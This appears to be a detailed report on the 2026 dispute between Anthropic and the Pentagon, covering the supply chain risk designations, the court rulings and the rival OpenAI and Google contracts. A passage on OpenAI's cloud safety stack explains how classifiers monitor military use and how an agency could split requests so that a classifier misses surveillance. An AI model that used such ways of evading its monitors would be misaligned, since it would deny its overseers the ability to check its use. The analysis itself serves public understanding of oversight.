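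The episode is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's limits interfered with an operation, but it still damaged the company's relationship with the Pentagon. In February, Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, told Gioino (2026) that the department was reviewing its dealings with Anthropic.

### The February ultimatum

The dispute was public by the end of January, when eWeek's *Pentagon and Anthropic at Odds Over Military AI Applications* (2026) described it, citing three people familiar with the talks. Michael later accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. Amodei had published his essay in January, and he gave the New York Times an interview on the same subject on 12 February. But administration officials were also briefing reporters anonymously, and Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

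On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude. He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it.

He then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. This 1950 law lets the president require companies to prioritise orders needed for national defence.

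The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that experts disagreed about whether the Act could force Anthropic to share its systems. Katie Sweeten, a former Justice Department liaison to the Pentagon, called the threat "a literal nuclear option". Even if using the Act this way was legal, it might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted. An order could perhaps have overridden the contract's terms, but Anthropic's own engineers would have had to train a model without the refusals.

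The two threats were also hard to reconcile. Using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. The district court later saw this as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. A military can depend on an unreliable supplier, but forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying it would make that problem worse.

Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement he accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access Hegseth had asked for, because in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values or could not yet do the work safely. Michael replied on X that Amodei was a liar with a "God complex" who wanted to control the US military personally.

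On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards. That night OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

### Why the talks failed

On 26 February, Parnell wrote on X that the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which Anthropic's limits had obstructed a military operation. If both were right, the Pentagon could have accepted the limits without changing anything it was doing.

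However, Parnell's assurance was incomplete. Officials might not count analysis of bought data as mass surveillance, and the Pentagon's own policy permits some autonomous weapons. Parnell may have been sincere, and the Pentagon may not have had either use in mind for Claude, but he was describing what the department wanted in February. A later defence secretary could want something else, and a contract clause would have given Anthropic a stronger claim against that secretary than a post on X.

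The dispute was partly about principle for both sides. Parnell also wrote that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Officials objected to the limits even though they were only contractual promises. Anthropic regarded giving up the limits as a betrayal of its purpose.

But neither side's principle ruled out an agreement. On 4 March, after the public break, Michael wrote to Amodei about his latest draft: "I think we are very close here." He added that he hoped it would work because he was running out of time. The next day, Amodei said that recent conversations had covered ways to serve the Pentagon that "adhere to our two narrow exceptions" (Fortune, 2026). Unless one of them misunderstood the draft, Michael was close to accepting some form of both limits.

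The Pentagon also had to consider the precedent. It was seeking the same standard from three other developers under Hegseth's January memorandum. Axios reported that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns. If Anthropic had kept its two exceptions, those companies would have had a good reason to ask for their own. That concern probably explains why the Pentagon fought so hard over uses it said it did not want.

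Mutual distrust made ambiguities harder to settle. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons in the Biden administration, told the Washington Post that the Pentagon doubted Anthropic would be a reliable vendor, while Anthropic worried about misuse of its technology. In one email, Pentagon official Emil Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases", but Amodei thought the law did not justify that trust.

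Anthropic and the Trump administration had also clashed politically. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Amodei had compared the administration's policy of selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment called the dispute "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". According to his financial disclosures, Michael also held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, but this does not establish that the stock influenced him.

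The draft of 4 March suggests that the remaining disagreement over wording was small, or at least that Michael thought so. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been "within inches" of a deal that would have satisfied both sides. It also described Hegseth's bottom line as "all lawful uses", so he might still have rejected a text that his negotiator liked.

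By the time Michael sent his email, Hegseth had signed the formal designation, dated 3 March. Anthropic received notice of it later on 4 March. The next day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) still described a possible resolution, but Michael then posted that there was no active negotiation.

The district court concluded that Michael was negotiating by email while Hegseth and Trump prepared and announced a public punishment. The judge thought it plausible that the Pentagon would have made a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic. Officials may also have seen the designation as a way to get better terms, which would explain why Michael kept negotiating after recommending it.

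The public fight had made an agreement harder to reach. On 4 March The Information published the internal memo in which Amodei accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of telling "straight up lies" about their deal. Michael later cited the memo in court as a reason for distrust. Hegseth had also said publicly on 27 February that his decision was final, so he would have had to reverse himself within a week to accept the contract Michael was drafting.

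## The supply chain risk designations and the court rulings

The government took four measures against Anthropic after the company refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. By the end of September, a judge in California had ruled against three of them, and an appeals court in Washington had upheld the fourth, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### The four measures

President Trump acted first. In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period.

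Many agencies obeyed Trump's order within hours or days. The August order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California lists what they did. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. Trump's order also reached agencies with no defence role, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

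A little over an hour after Trump's post, Pete Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced his own ban, under which no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sews Army uniforms from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban and asked the court to assume that Hegseth had not meant it. But he never withdrew the post, and in March the lawyers would not agree to an order blocking the ban.

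On 4 March Anthropic received notice of two formal designations. One, under Section 3252, a power Congress gave the Pentagon in 2010, barred the company from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding troops. The other, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), barred Claude from the Pentagon's information systems, including anything a contractor supplied. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told officials to write the ban into current and future contracts.

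These powers had almost never been used. The legal site Lawfare found one earlier publicly reported case, from September 2025. It also noted that FASCSA can potentially apply to all federal contracts, while Section 3252 applies only to the Pentagon's.

| Measure | What it did | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Unlawful retaliation; blocked for the agencies that acted on it |
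| Hegseth's ban, 27 February | Told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic | Set aside |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems | Set aside |
| FASCSA designation, 3 March | Excluded Claude from Pentagon systems, including through contractors | In force |

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The two statutes define a supply chain risk in similar language, but the small differences largely decided the cases.

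| Element | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | A national security system | A "covered article", which includes most information technology |
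| With what result | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its function, use or operation |

The words "adversary" and "subvert" in Section 3252 suggest an enemy working in secret. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". But FASCSA's "any person" plainly includes a friendly American supplier. "Manipulate" can mean to tamper with something or just to control it, as a pilot manipulates the controls of an aircraft.

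Both lists also begin with "sabotage" and "maliciously" and end with a general verb after "or otherwise". Lawyers often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Read that way, "otherwise manipulate" would cover only hostile acts similar to sabotage, and FASCSA would be closer to Section 3252 than it first appears.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March over Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the Section 3252 designation. Judge Rita Lin blocked all three with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and gave her full ruling on 27 August.

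Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the Section 3252 definition. Emil Michael had written in his March memorandum that the company met it because its restrictive terms gave it "an operational veto". Lin answered that Congress had aimed the statute at covert acts and hacks, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic's hostility in the press showed that it might turn to sabotage. Lin found nothing to support that inference. She reasoned that the statute would not limit the defence secretary at all if an official's distrust were enough to justify a designation.

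The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards that were supposed to prevent a hasty designation. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not explain this. One obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, with Anthropic's help. The Pentagon's regulations also required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided the assessment instead. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI, but the regulations had not changed. He dated his memorandum 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the designation.

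Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin relied mostly on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum as a reason for the higher risk.

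The government's best reply was that Dario Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, and that officials acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and that the company had received a Top Secret clearance in that time. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also told the court that it feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have spared Anthropic from punishment.

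Courts apply a more lenient test to government restrictions on speech when the government acts as an employer or a customer, and its lawyers asked Judge Lin to use that test. She refused because a customer may cancel a contract but does not normally order other companies not to do business with the supplier. She added that Anthropic would win under the lenient test too.

Lin ruled that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government labelled it a danger. Anthropic did not see Michael's reasons until after it had sued, and it could easily have corrected his mistaken belief that the company could switch Claude off during an operation. Nine days earlier, a federal appeals court had held that Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, was entitled to that kind of notice before the Pentagon listed it as a "Chinese military company".

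Anthropic did not win every claim. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not developed it enough. She also wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her ruling does not require any agency to use Claude. This leaves a serious gap in protection for developers that want to keep usage limits, because a customer can still leave over a refused term even though a court may lift a punishment for the refusal.

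### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the FASCSA designation separately. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the statute gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed its petition the same day it sued in California.

On 8 April, three of the court's judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails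 for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and they sped up the case. At the hearing in May, judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, Bloomberg Government reported.

On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both opinions at length.

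The majority's argument starts from the words "any person" and "manipulate". Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but he wrote that neither term requires a bad motive, so the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He then treated training as a form of manipulation. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and by doing so it could deny the Pentagon a function it wants.

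Anthropic had stressed that it could not alter or disable a model after delivery. The majority answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a better argument than Michael's original one, because it holds even if Anthropic has no secret switch. Without new versions, the military's model would soon be outdated, but accepting them would make the military depend on how Anthropic trained them.

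But the same argument applies to every AI developer. OpenAI and Google also decide through training what their models will do, and any developer could withhold a function from its next version. If ordinary training counts as manipulation, the statute does little to distinguish a dangerous supplier from a normal one and leaves that decision mainly to the official who applies it.

The majority was equally deferential on the remaining points:

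- **Less drastic measures:** Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor.
- **Advance notice:** Any failure to give notice had done no harm. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its reasons on 19 March, considered the company's response and rejected it on 3 June. The need to move quickly also satisfied the constitutional requirement of due process.
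- **Free speech:** The Constitution protected Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety, but that was not why Hegseth excluded the company. He did so because of its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

Henderson would have limited "manipulate" to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because of the words listed alongside it. She concluded that Congress did not mean the statute to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

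Each side has a good textual argument. In its 2018 definition, Congress used "any person" where Section 3252 has "adversary", and "manipulate" where it has "subvert", which suggests that it wanted a wider power. But on the majority's reading, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" add almost nothing, since nearly everything they describe is also manipulation. Henderson's reading gives those words some effect of their own and still lets the government exclude a domestic saboteur. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's own words suggest that it had other threats in mind.

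### How both rulings can stand

Lin and the D.C. Circuit reviewed different measures under different statutes. Lin had no authority over the FASCSA designation, because Congress gave such cases exclusively to the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. A supplier can therefore meet the FASCSA definition, which covers what "any person may manipulate", without meeting the Section 3252 definition, which covers only what "an adversary may subvert".

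The courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the action to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Hegseth had tied the threat of designation to that term before Amodei made his public statement, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But the dispute had been in the news since January, and both Hegseth's post and Michael's memorandum complained about Anthropic's public statements, which supports Lin's finding.

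Most likely, Anthropic would have lost its Pentagon work over the refusal in any case, and the public quarrel made the punishment much harsher. This would also fit the two outcomes fairly well. Lin was reviewing a government-wide order and a ban on private business, and the Pentagon needed neither to change suppliers.

### Appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) sets out the company's four arguments. Anthropic says the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It says Hegseth claimed urgency "in a single conclusory sentence" and so avoided giving the advance notice that Congress required. It argues that an American company has now received less protection than alleged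 foreign terrorist organisations. It also says the majority overlooked Hegseth's own words when it found no retaliation. The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation.

The complaint about notice may interest the full court most, because courts often rehear cases when their own panels seem to disagree, and the same court decided Hesai only five weeks before the Anthropic ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supports the petition, as do former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

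The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. If the court grants it, the judges will ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment, but the exclusion will remain in force unless they also suspend it.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. WIRED, which Bot Mutiny cites, expected that both disputes could take years.

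### What the measures cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It estimated that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". These are the company's own forecasts, made to obtain a court order, but the government did not rebut them.

Some of the damage began before the injunction. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in a nonmilitary project for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members were ending contracts and rebuilding products without clear guidance on what the rules required.

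Government lawyers replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen in the following months. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since late March. But no court suspended the FASCSA designation, so Anthropic grew while it was in force. The company could evidently survive exclusion from Pentagon systems alone. The threat to its whole business came from Trump's order and Hegseth's ban, which frightened customers with little or no connection to defence.

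The remaining designation may still cost Anthropic more business than it legally prohibits. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may lawfully use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but it would have to keep that work separate and be ready to prove that it has done so. Some companies will find it easier to buy another model.

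### Mythos and continued government use

While the government defended these measures in court, parts of it were seeking access to Anthropic's newest technology. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos.

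Lin cited news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic's products a danger to its systems about six weeks earlier.

Lin treated this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur, and noted that the government had offered no explanation. One possible explanation is that an agency could use Mythos to search for flaws in software, where engineers can check each result, and still not want Claude inside a system commanders depend on in battle. That concern would justify a narrow exclusion from some military systems, but not an order for housing regulators to stop using Claude.

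Civilian agencies have been free to use Claude since Lin's injunction. The Pentagon has largely replaced Claude, so Anthropic could win the rehearing and still have lost most of its business there.

### What a developer risks by refusing a term

A developer that refuses a Pentagon term can lose the contract, and no court has questioned that. Since September it also risks exclusion under FASCSA, which would prevent it from supplying the Pentagon through other companies' products. The developer's good intentions would not protect it from exclusion, and the Pentagon could notify it after making the decision. The heads of other agencies have the same power to exclude. Because Congress sends all challenges to these exclusions to the D.C. Circuit, the majority's reading will govern every future FASCSA exclusion unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it.

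Lin's ruling protects a developer from punishment for explaining its limits in public, but the D.C. Circuit held that refusing the term was itself a sufficient reason for exclusion. A company that declined in private would therefore be in the same position under FASCSA as Anthropic.

The wider punishments are harder for the government to repeat while Lin's ruling stands. But they were in force for four weeks before she blocked them, and Anthropic needed six months and a large legal team to get a final decision. A smaller developer with a few big customers among defence contractors might lose those customers in the first month, so it would have good reason to accept the term even if it expected to win in court.

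Timing probably matters too. Anthropic's models were already in military systems when the company refused, so the Pentagon had something to remove and could call the company's control over new versions a danger. If a developer insists on its limits before its first sale, officials have much less to exclude, although its model may still reach the Pentagon inside a contractor's software.

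## The agreements signed by OpenAI, Google and others

On 27 February 2026, a few hours after Pete Hegseth moved to blacklist Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted "all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had refused, but said it had secured Anthropic's two limits. xAI had accepted the standard a few days earlier, and six more companies did so by 1 May.

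Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contacted Emil Michael one day after the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and they had a framework within 24 hours, according to a New York Times account cited by The Decoder. OpenAI says it wanted to calm the dispute. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

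OpenAI published extracts from the contract on 28 February, along with three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

### What the February clauses forbid

The extracts first allow the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes, consistent with the law, "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". This wording forbids nothing that the law allows. The Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, and the extracts do not specify whose protocols apply. If Congress or the Pentagon relaxes a rule, the range of permitted uses would normally expand.

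The next sentence bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This adds no new prohibition, because the Pentagon must already keep a human in control in those cases, and the contract lets the model direct the weapon in all others. Human control may be required in few cases, since Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not obviously the same as control. The ban on other high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already need a human's approval. In September an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out using the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026), but the published clause is much narrower.

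The contract also requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous systems, under the 25 January 2023 version of the directive. The Pentagon already had to do this testing, but citing a dated version could keep the requirement in place if the revision President Trump ordered in June weakens the testing rules. The sentence on human control refers to Pentagon policy without a date, so a new directive could loosen that requirement.

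For intelligence work, the contract lists rules that already bind the Pentagon, including two statutes, Executive Order 12333, the department's own directives and the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. It prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so it apparently allows monitoring under some constraint. It also allows domestic law enforcement where the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other laws permit it. These terms add no restrictions beyond existing law, and the contract doesn't tie them to the law as of a particular date. If the president amended the executive order, for example, the amended version would probably apply.

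OpenAI disagrees with that last point. Its head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said the company had intended "lawful" to mean lawful under the laws in force when the contract was signed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) cites 150 years of Supreme Court precedent to argue that courts read such a phrase as the law at the time of performance. Lawfare points out that nobody can assess OpenAI's claim without the full agreement. An unpublished clause might settle the matter in OpenAI's favour. The critics have the better argument on the published text, except about the testing rules.

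### The March additions

Critics quickly noticed that the February text covered only "private information", which would have left the Pentagon free to analyse location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", TechRadar reported. Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract. He told staff that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop*.

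On 2 March OpenAI published two new sentences of its agreement with the Pentagon. One bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The other states that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

This goes beyond the law, which lets agencies buy and analyse such data. On a natural reading, the analyst in the hypothetical case could not use OpenAI's model to name the protesters. The clause also omits the word "mass", so it should protect a few judges or journalists as well as a whole population. It would probably remain effective after a change in surveillance law better than the February text would, because it contains its own prohibition.

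Only days earlier, the Pentagon had reportedly asked Anthropic to drop a clause on bulk data. A Pentagon official told Axios that the addition proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The addition suggests that officials could accept a limit on surveillance from a company that had already agreed to "all lawful purposes".

Critics mainly object to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because the clause may not cover searches of Americans' messages that agencies collect while targeting foreigners. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the wording a "get out of jail free card". The objection is weaker in the analyst's case, because someone who asks a model to identify protesters is plainly doing it on purpose.

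Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would regard compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the contract's published text does leave "surveillance", "tracking" and "monitoring" undefined. Its explicit mention of bought data makes that narrow reading harder to defend but does not rule it out.

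The clause also begins with "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might argue that it only restates the law. OpenAI may have encouraged that reading. When someone on X asked Mulligan whether the contract would allow analysis of commercial data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". But the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data and searched it, with its lawyers' approval. If OpenAI's negotiators thought this was already illegal, the two sides may have understood the clause differently.

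OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. No law bars the NSA from using a developer's models, so this would be a real restriction, and a change in surveillance law would not remove it. But OpenAI said the Pentagon had "affirmed" this, and the published contract language does not include it. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was in the contract, partly because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said such an exclusion would belong in the contract, not in a tweet.

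Even if the exclusion is binding, the two sides could lift it by signing another agreement, and the public might not see the terms. Mulligan wrote that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

### What OpenAI can see and stop

OpenAI relies less on these clauses than on its control of the system. It runs the models only in the cloud, with classifiers and other checks that it calls a safety stack. It says it will not supply "guardrails off" models or install any of its models on devices such as drones. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The company argues that a contractual promise does little if the developer cannot check that it is kept, and that this arrangement lets OpenAI "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

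The blogger thezvi objected in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had supplied classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. But the US District Court later found that the monitor on Claude Gov could not block anything. According to The Intercept, Dario Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had been used in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. OpenAI's arrangement could in principle help a developer answer such questions better.

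Classifiers are also better at catching mass surveillance than at catching a single misuse. If a classifier flagged only 1% of forbidden requests, a programme that made 10,000 of them would still produce about 100 flags, which would probably be enough to prompt an investigation.

The calculation assumes that each request gives the classifier some sign of its purpose. An agency could keep the list of protesters in an ordinary database and ask the model only to summarise one person's messages or decide whether two addresses belong to the same man. An analyst pursuing a foreign spy might make the same requests. They would not normally show the classifier where the records came from or whether a court had approved the search.

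OpenAI's cleared staff could ask how the Pentagon uses its system, but it is unclear how much they would see. The Pentagon has more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, and OpenAI has not explained how its experts would oversee their use of the system. A national security lawyer consulted by Astral Codex Ten was very sceptical that the Pentagon would keep OpenAI's staff meaningfully involved in sensitive work. A contract amendment dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, assigns OpenAI engineers to help government employees set up and use the system, including at combatant commands. These engineers might notice abuse, but their job is to make the product useful, and secrecy rules would limit whom they could tell.

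The cloud-only rule also protects less against autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. The company says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. As Astral Codex Ten replies, a model in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. Today's large models are probably too slow for much of that steering, and an enemy can jam the connection. But a model in a data centre could choose the targets and leave the flying to simpler software on the drone.

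### Whether OpenAI may block a lawful use

OpenAI's control over its safety stack helps only if the company may block uses that the law allows. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the stack, and Boaz Barak, one of its researchers, has suggested that it may block some lawful uses. If he is right, OpenAI won more than Anthropic asked for, since Anthropic wanted only contractual promises. It would be strange for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic over a contractual restriction and, on the same day, accept OpenAI's power to block lawful uses.

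OpenAI's discretion appears to be narrower. Altman told staff in early March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept. Perhaps OpenAI can design its filters as it likes, but the Pentagon can insist on changes or leave if the filters obstruct its work. OpenAI has not published any clause that settles this. The "System Oversight" section of the February amendment may do so, but the government redacted all of it.

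*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a released, amended version of OpenAI's 2025 contract in which the Pentagon sought a special model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number. OpenAI says that the released text was an earlier draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final contract does not contain it.

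The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but a few hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, told him to disregard that. OpenAI's denial may well be true, since it is specific and an agency can easily release the wrong file. Even if it is, the Pentagon had asked for a model that rarely refuses, and whoever runs the safety stack will face that pressure again at each renewal.

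OpenAI's approach could protect more than Anthropic's contract did if the company has the right to block lawful surveillance and is willing to use it. OpenAI says it has this right, but outsiders cannot check that until it publishes the relevant part of the agreement.

### Google's agreement

Google signed its classified agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, citing The Information, reported that the contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The Pentagon accesses the models through an API, which lets its own software send them requests.

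Google's agreement with the Pentagon says that the company's technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers usually write prohibitions with "shall not", and experts told Fortune that the agreement's wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee at least something on domestic surveillance and that Google's did not.

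Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). If a filter blocked the analyst's lawful search for protesters, Google would have to change it. It is less clear whether Google would also have to retrain a model that refused the search. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so unpublished clauses might undermine its assurances too.

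Google defends the deal by saying that it sells the Pentagon its ordinary commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms", in a statement quoted by Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms, as Tom's Hardware reported. However, it apparently cannot stop the Pentagon from using Gemini as part of a weapon.

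### xAI and the agreements of 1 May

| Company | Date of classified agreement | Known limits beyond the law | Control of safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Reported 23 February | None known | Not known |
| OpenAI | 27 February, with additions in March | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, even with bought data | OpenAI says it has full discretion |
| Google | 27 April | A statement that some uses "should not" happen | Google must adjust them on request |
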